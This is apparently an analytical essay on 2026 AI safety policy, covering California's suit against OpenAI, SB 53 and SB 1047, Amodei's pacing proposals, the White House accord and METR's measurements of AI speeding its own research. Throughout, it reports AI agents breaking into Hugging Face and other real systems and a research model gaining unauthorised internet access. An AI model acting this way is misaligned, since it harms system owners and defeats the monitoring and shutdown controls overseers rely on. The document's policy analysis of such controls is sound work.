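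Bonta is asking for civil penalties of $2,500 per violation, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026). He counts 80 known incidents. If each counted as one violation, OpenAI would owe only $200,000. He also makes much more serious demands, asking a judge to make the company change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

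Newsom has also moved back towards SB 1047, the bill he vetoed. Kuang (2026) reports in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* that on September 18 Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend how to require a "kill switch" and outside evaluations, both of which were in the bill. He also asked them how to make companies report more kinds of loss of control over AI.

In the same month, Newsom signed two laws that set standards for independent AI auditors and create a state register of them, according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. One of them, SB 813, creates a voluntary system starting in January 2027, so companies can still decline an assessment. This change is consistent with Newsom's 2024 demand for evidence, because the break-ins provided some. But waiting for evidence worked only because the first incidents did limited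 damage.

### Attempts to override state law

The US Constitution lets Congress pre-empt state laws, which means replacing or blocking them with federal law. In 2025 some members of Congress proposed barring states from enforcing their own AI rules for ten years. The Senate rejected this in July. In November Bonta and the attorneys general of 35 other states and territories opposed a second attempt, in a defence bill, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta, Bipartisan Coalition Urge Congress to Stand Up*. Congress left the proposal out of the bill it passed.

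President Trump then signed an executive order aimed at blocking state AI safety laws, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*. An executive order can't repeal a state law by itself, but the federal government can sue states or withhold money from them. SB 53 was still in force in September 2026, when Newsom proposed in an order to build on it. That month Bonta and other attorneys general asked Congress to regulate large AI models, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). The federal government has so far reached only a voluntary agreement with the companies.

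One national standard would be simpler for companies than 50 different ones. California accepts this argument within its borders. According to CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025), the law prevents cities and counties from making their own rules about catastrophic risk from frontier developers. SB 53 also lets the state accept incident reports made under federal rules that are at least as strict. The argument supports replacing state laws with a federal one, but it does little to justify blocking them while no federal law exists.

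### Two rules for deciding

In a cost-benefit analysis, governments add up the probable good and bad effects of a decision and approve it if the total is positive. Under the precautionary principle, governments should act against a grave harm before anyone has proved that it will happen. SB 1047 was precautionary. A legislative analysis described the bill's targets as models "so advanced that they are not yet known to exist".

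John McGinnis, an American law professor, argues that AI's benefits are certain and its dangers speculative, so the benefits should prevail. But many of the largest benefits, such as curing most diseases by 2036, are speculative too. His argument also works better against a ban than against either California bill. A company that had to test a model before release could still sell it afterwards, so most of the benefits would still arrive.

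Other legal scholars defend precaution. In *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) acknowledge that experts disagree about the probability of extinction from AI. They argue that governments must act without waiting for certainty, both because the possible harm is so great and because the right to life in international law obliges them to. The best-known statement of the precautionary principle, in the United Nations' 1992 Rio Declaration, calls only for "cost-effective measures".

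Cass Sunstein, a legal scholar who oversaw federal regulation under President Obama, has long criticised stronger versions of the precautionary principle. He argues that a rule against every possible grave harm would also forbid regulation, because regulation can itself cause grave harm, such as deaths from delaying a medicine. But in *Averting Catastrophe* (2021) he defends choosing the option with the least bad worst case when that worst case is catastrophic, nobody can reliably estimate its probability, and avoiding it would not require giving up too much.

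Narayanan and Kapoor oppose restrictions based on estimates of extinction risk because the estimates are unreliable. On Sunstein's view, this unreliability is a reason to avoid the worst case, provided the restriction is not too burdensome.

### Cost-benefit analysis of SB 1047

Suppose complying with SB 1047 cost $10 million per model, a tenth of the smallest training budget it covered. To justify that cost, the bill would have to make a $500 million cyberattack two percentage points less likely. For a pandemic that would kill a million people, reducing its probability by one in a million would be enough if each life is valued at $10 million.

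Lost innovation could cost far more than compliance. If the bill delayed a 10% rise in output by a month, the cost would be about $700 per American. To justify that cost, the bill would have to lower each person's risk of death by about 1 in 14,000. If the extinction risk is 5%, the bill would need to eliminate only 1/700 of that risk. If the delay also postponed a superintelligence that could prevent every death, the bill would need to eliminate about 1/70 of it.

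Mandatory tests and audits could plausibly achieve either, so on these figures Newsom should have signed the bill. The conclusion would change if the extinction risk were a thousandth of 5%, or if the bill delayed AI by many years. It would also change if the bill did nothing to reduce the risk, perhaps because companies moved their training outside the state's jurisdiction or because the dangerous models cost less than $100 million to train.

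### Precaution applied to SB 53

The precautionary principle supports signing SB 53, because publishing safety plans is a small burden for large companies and the possible harm is severe. This would still be true if the estimated risk were lower, unless it were negligible.

Evidence that the law does not reduce the danger would matter more. OpenAI had published safety rules before the Hugging Face break-in, but the rules did not prevent it. If disclosure has little effect on what companies do, SB 53 is hardly a precaution, and the principle would call for something stronger, such as the audits and shutdown requirement in SB 1047.

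Stronger safety measures can create their own dangers. SB 1047 would have required developers to consider that shutting down a model could disrupt critical infrastructure. If hospitals and power companies came to depend on a model, shutting it down might kill people, and the precautionary principle would count against doing so except in the gravest emergency.

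## The 2026 proposal to slow AI development and the White House accord

California's laws do not limit how fast companies may make AI more capable. In July 2026, Anthropic co-founders Dario Amodei and Jared Kaplan and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement that said society might need a way to slow down. The Greek news site Insider.gr reports that the signatories wanted the option of slowing down to allow time to deal with new risks, and warned that competition makes it hard for a company to do this alone. Pacing means slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up, without halting development.

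### The summer's incidents and OpenAI's first pause

In the same month, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI and Anthropic announced about a week apart that their models had gained unauthorised access to real systems. Both companies paused some evaluations while they added monitoring, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026).

The companies gave up little by pausing evaluations, since they could keep training models. OpenAI gave up more on August 18, when it announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, as Axios reported. OpenAI presumably acted because of the attack, a harm that had already occurred, and the benefit it gave up was a little progress in a close race.

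### Coxon resigns and Hubinger agrees with him

On September 8, Jacob Coxon announced that he was leaving Anthropic and the AI industry. He was 27 and had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, working on pretraining, the stage when a model learns from enormous amounts of data. He wrote that the two companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives".

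Coxon's case doesn't fit very well with the suspicion, common among sceptics, that AI companies talk about extinction to make their products seem powerful. He had been at Anthropic for four months and would have received his first shares after six, according to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*. He also said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat a competitor. He worried about what would happen later, because people under pressure to race have to cut corners. He thought companies were using an excessive fear of China and of each other to justify going faster.

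According to Attack of the Fanboy's *Why Did Anthropic Researcher Jacob Coxon Resign?*, Coxon called the summer's break-ins "warning shots" that made a deal between American companies more realistic. But he doubted that such a deal would prevent a global race, and thought preventing one might require a temporary ban on improving models.

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right and put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. He added that Anthropic was trying its best but did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence" (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). The estimate was his own, not the company's. He considers the risk from today's models low, according to Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’*, so his estimate depends on how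 quickly companies build much stronger ones.

Coxon and Hubinger agreed that the danger was real, but Coxon left because he thought the harm of adding to the race outweighed any good he could do from inside a company. Hubinger stayed, apparently because he still saw enough benefit in working on alignment at the frontier. Stanciuc explains the choice as a trap in which researchers keep working because they think a less careful competitor would take over if they stopped.

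Politicians responded quickly. Senator Bernie Sanders said he would introduce a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence. He pointed out that the people building the technology admit it could threaten humanity's future, and he evidently thought this danger outweighed the benefits of continuing.

### Why Amodei rejected a slowdown in 2023 and wanted one in 2026

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on September 12, reversing his January view that nobody could substantially slow AI development.

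Amodei still thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when campaigners first asked for one, because researchers could not have used the time well. The models of 2023 could not act coherently as agents and were not capable of much deception or hacking. He compared studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models misbehave in complicated ways, so researchers can learn from them. Bostrom gives a similar reason for pausing late.

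A reasonable objection to this argument is that a slower pace in 2023 would also have given governments more time to pass laws and set up inspections, neither of which requires a model that can deceive people. Amodei himself now lists time for public deliberation among the benefits of pacing.

Two developments changed his mind. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build the next generation of AI. The second was the attack by OpenAI's agents, which did little damage. He thought that more capable agents that were equally misaligned could do a great deal. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, a group of such agents could take over computers across the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

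Amodei wrote that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could "greatly reduce the risk that something goes seriously wrong". Developers would use the time to improve alignment, study what happens inside models and test them for longer, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. If dangerous agents are 6 to 12 months away, an extra year would at least double the time available. It would also delay the cures he hopes for. But if Hubinger's 10% estimate is right, a year's delay that removed a tenth of that risk would save 83 million lives in expectation, more than the roughly 62 million people who die from all causes in a year.

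His plan has three steps:

1. Embedded evaluators: outside experts work inside each frontier company with access like an employee's. They check its training methods as well as its finished models, and report incidents.
2. Democratic coordination: companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress.
3. Global coordination: democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, and take seriously the difficulty of checking compliance.

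The first step makes the others easier, because a company that slows down wants to know that its rivals are slowing down too. Amodei borrowed the idea from banking, where government supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's staff. Anthropic committed to this step immediately. The second step is harder because some forms of coordination would need government support to be legal, presumably since competition law restricts agreements between rivals. The third step is harder still, because Amodei is asking China to slow down while he also wants to preserve the United States' lead by keeping advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China, and China may well refuse.

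The risk of losing control of agents like those in July decided the matter for Amodei. He asked for a slower pace rather than a halt because he wanted to protect medical progress and the American lead.

### Who supported him and who did not

Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that companies needed to pace frontier AI development and promised to give evaluators the same kind of access. Elon Musk replied only "Dario is right", according to Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*. Demis Hassabis's Google DeepMind also supported the call, but President Trump and Nvidia's Jensen Huang disagreed, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*.

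As in August, a specific failure led OpenAI to pause briefly. The company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI wrote that frontier training now runs without live internet access and that a central system can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

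But OpenAI did not slow its product releases. On September 29 it introduced a new personal assistant and other tools designed to work more independently. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) notes that the New York Times reported that day that OpenAI's executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the break-ins. Altman said that OpenAI would delay selling shares to the public until it could "make confident safety decisions", though it was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors. OpenAI delayed a share sale and some training because of the danger of an accident, but it put the commercial benefit first when releasing products.

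Despite its support, Google also released four frontier models between mid-October and November 18. In his three words, Musk did not say which harm worried him or what he would give up to avoid it.

Trump stressed the economic benefit. He vowed not to "stifle" a technology that he expects to surpass the Industrial Revolution, and according to Basu, Trump increasingly sees American dominance in AI as central to his legacy. His administration also wants to beat China, so the harm that mattered most to him was losing the race. Huang's company sells most of the chips that frontier developers use, and slower training could reduce its sales. At the White House, Huang argued that trust and innovation do not conflict, because companies earn trust through safety.

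Amodei welcomed the incident channel that China and the United States agreed to. The channel could keep an accident from turning into a military crisis, which would harm both countries, but it does not require either to slow AI development.

Some critics suspected Amodei of self-interest, because Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. Its draft prospectus set out a path to a value of more than $2 trillion and warned that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". A rule that slows every company equally would benefit whichever company is ahead, and Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing need not sacrifice "commercial advantage". Outsiders therefore have reason to check his claims, but his possible self-interest doesn't reduce the danger or change the fact that the summer's incidents happened.

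### What the companies agreed at the White House

On September 29, Trump and the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The name is misleading because the accord is about present frontier AI, not superintelligence. On the same day, Trump ordered the government to replace the term "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026).

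The accord fits on one page. It commits each company to four layers of controls and audits, which Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes in detail:

1. The company monitors what its models can do and how well aligned they are, both in training and in use. It pays particular attention to cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and makes sure that models do not hack into systems in unintended ways.
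2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator makes the same check.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from the internal team and the outside auditors, and makes sure that the company acts on them.

Each layer is supposed to catch what the one before it missed. An engineer might overlook a gap in the monitoring, and someone on the internal team might be reluctant to delay a release, but the outside auditor has less to lose by objecting. If the company ignored the auditor, the board committee could intervene. If the report about ignored warnings at OpenAI is right, this arrangement might have helped there by giving the warnings another route to the board.

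The whole accord is voluntary and adds no legal duty, though Trump called it "morally binding". Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord neither appoints a common auditor nor specifies a testing method. The companies agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, and accepted that it "may make sense" to turn the four layers into law over time.

The auditor's task is also narrow. Auditors assess whether a company's controls are "operating as intended", but the company decides what the controls are meant to do, so weak controls could pass if they worked as designed. California's SB 53 has a similar gap, though under that law the state can fine a company that breaks its own commitments.

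None of the four layers limits the pace of development. A company could let a model design its successor without human help and still comply if its monitoring worked. The third layer resembles Amodei's embedded evaluators, but occasional audits would satisfy it, whereas he wants evaluators inside the company all the time. The accord also covers only its six signatories, none of which is Chinese.

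Trump got a safety agreement that did not slow AI development in the United States. The companies, which had to answer for the summer's break-ins, could reassure customers without accepting a new law. Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Amodei also signed, but told reporters the accord was only "a start".

### How fast AI is speeding up its own development

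Whether a voluntary accord is enough depends partly on how much time there is to replace it with something stronger. METR has the best independent measurements of AI progress. It measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and Kinniment and colleagues report that public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. They estimate that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months. If that continued for a year, it would grow about tenfold, to 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks.

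METR examined Anthropic's internal data for 11 weeks and estimated that the company's progress has roughly doubled in speed. Progress on Anthropic's index of test scores was 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR ruled out faster growth in training computation as the cause.

This is close to a threshold Anthropic set for itself. Luisa Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that the company planned to have stronger security and monitoring in place by the time AI enabled it to make two years of progress in one. In August, Anthropic said its models had not reached that point. In November, Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote that they seemed to have passed it.

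People still direct the research. Anthropic's staff reported that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, yet overall progress only doubled. Both figures could be right if the work that AI speeds up twelvefold used to take 55% of the time and the other 45% takes as long as ever. In that case, the overall speed-up would stay below about 2.2 times, however fast the AI-assisted work became. Progress could accelerate much further only if AI took over more of the remaining work, such as choosing which experiments to run. METR found no clear bottleneck that would prevent this over the next 12 months, but it was not confident about that. Staff may also exaggerate how much AI helps them.

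Outsiders cannot fully check these conclusions. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions by saying the details could help others go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). That reason is plausible, but the redactions also show that embedded evaluators can learn a great deal that they are not free to tell the public or Congress.

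OpenAI's data suggest that AI is less capable in everyday research than METR's 27 hours implies. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that by October agents succeeded at 46% of its research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. Their success rate was 79% at monitoring training runs but only 25% at writing some of the code that runs finished models. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues from such figures that METR's charts greatly overstate what AI can do in real work, and that the gap is growing.

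Naam is right about the level of ability. A horizon of about three hours is a ninth of 27 hours, a gap of roughly 11 months at METR's rate of doubling. But the same data show rapid improvement:

| Length of OpenAI research task | Success in March | Success in October |
|---|---|---|
| Two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |

In October, agents' success rate fell by 11 percentage points when the length of a task doubled. If another doubling lowered it by the same amount, agents would succeed at about 24% of tasks lasting 8 to 16 hours, roughly their success rate in March on tasks a quarter as long. The length of tasks they complete at that rate would then have doubled twice in seven months, nearly the pace METR found. Naam finds much slower growth in the length of tasks that agents complete 80% of the time. Agents' reliability may therefore be improving more slowly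 than their ability to succeed occasionally, and a company would need reliability before it let AI run its research alone.

The evidence is more consistent about speed than about how close AI is to replacing researchers. thezvi thinks a simple extrapolation puts AI less than a year from being able to build its successors without people. It could take a year longer if AI's performance on real research lags its performance on METR's tests by as much as OpenAI's figures suggest.

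### What a delay of weeks or years would hold back

METR's doubling rate gives a rough measure of how much AI progress a pause would delay. The table shows how much longer the tasks AI can complete would have become if progress had continued during each pause, and compares the length of the pause with the American lead over China. Amodei thinks this lead is rarely more than 6 to 12 months, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

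| Delay | Growth in task length held back | Share of the lead over China |
|---|---|---|
| 11 days (OpenAI's September pause) | 7% | 3% to 6% |
| Six weeks | 30% | 12% to 23% |
| One year | 10 times | 100% to 200% |
| Two years | 100 times | 200% to 400% |

The first two rows are upper limits, because a company that delays one training run can still improve its other models. OpenAI's pause gave the company enough time to repair its containment, but not nearly enough to develop a new alignment method.

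The extra year or two that Amodei wants would be a much larger change, and it would use up the whole American lead if China kept going at full speed. That is probably why he combines pacing with chip restrictions, which could slow China without its agreement. If those restrictions failed, he would have to choose between the extra time and the lead.

### Amodei's November essay and his five principles

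Political interest in a law had grown by late November. *Страх от загуба на контрол* (2026) notes that Democrats were due to take control of Congress in January 2027. Anthropic had also just sold shares to the public for the first time. On November 30, Amodei published a second essay about pacing.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) begins with the question of whether AI's benefits are worth its risks. Amodei argues that the risk depends on how carefully developers train a model, how well they can see what it is doing, and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong. He rejects the idea that AI is a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed probability of disaster. The decision is therefore about how to build AI as well as whether to build it.

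This is a good objection to anyone who treats P(doom) as a fact of nature. But some risk would remain after every precaution, and someone would still have to judge whether it was low enough. Amodei believes that AI can be built safely and writes that Anthropic would stop if it concluded otherwise. thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, finds no explanation of why Amodei believes this or how he would notice if he were wrong. Hubinger's admission that Anthropic has no plan for aligning superintelligence makes the question more pressing. A safe method may exist even if nobody is on course to find it in time.

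Amodei proposes a federal law with five principles, which Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* sets out. The law would apply only to frontier companies:

1. Risk assessments: companies would assess a new frontier model when they start to train it or use it internally, as well as before release.
2. Testing and auditing: government agencies or licensed outsiders would test models, and regulators could block training, internal use or release if the risk was unacceptable.
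3. Embedded evaluators: every frontier company would have to admit them.
4. A speed limit on self-improvement: a much more capable new model could not help to develop its successors for 60 to 90 days, except in safety work. An agency could extend the wait.
5. Pacing: regulators could stop a company from training or using models above certain levels of capability until its safety measures had improved to match.

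These principles would require much of what the White House accord leaves to the companies. Amodei no longer thinks self-regulation is enough, because one careless company could endanger everyone. He also wants states to be free to pass stricter laws and companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness.

The speed limit could noticeably slow development. Anthropic finished training three internal models between July and October, according to The Indian Express. With a 90-day wait, a model finished in mid-July could not have helped with research on new capabilities until mid-October, by which time the third model was finished or nearly so. Anthropic's own experimental rule requires a wait of only 14 days, which gives people some time to study a new model but would barely slow the cycle. The limit's effect would also depend on what counts as "much more capable", since a company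 could try to avoid the wait by improving its models in small steps.

The fifth principle needs a way to measure capability, but Amodei does not propose specific thresholds. According to thezvi's *AI #196*, OpenAI suggested one possible measure in November, based on how well a model predicts text after pretraining. A limit based only on this measure would miss much of what models learn later through reinforcement learning, including many of the skills that make agents dangerous.

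Anthropic has also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei wrote that no safety incident had prompted the delay, according to La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*. The company wanted to improve the model's security and alignment first. It has moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work, plans to add more than 100 others, and has fixed over 18,000 internal security problems. It will not release new frontier models until it is better at detecting misuse. These steps put Anthropic at a disadvantage while its rivals continue, so they are better evidence of sincerity than the essay. But Anthropic had released its latest models only three weeks earlier, and it describes the steps as experiments that it may not keep.

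Critics attacked the essay from both sides. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, objected that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but never addresses how to align the officials who could switch it off. He also expects large companies to write the rules in their own favour. His first objection is serious, because an agency that can stop training could abuse that power or serve one company's interests. Limiting the law to frontier companies spares small ones most of the cost, but a newcomer trying to reach the frontier would still have to bear that cost.

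thezvi supports most of the five principles but considers them too weak. He notes that companies can write risk reports that satisfy the rules without revealing much, and that the evaluators already working inside companies have not received the full access that was promised. He also wants Amodei to say whether he would favour an indefinite pause if every country joined it. Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian countries might build powerful AI first. A worldwide pause would remove that reason but not the others he gives, which are AI's benefits and his belief that people can build it safely.

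Amodei's deciding concern in November was that AI would build its successors faster than people could check them. Congress has not passed any of his five principles. Unless Anthropic extends the delay, it will begin training its next model in January, when the new Congress meets.
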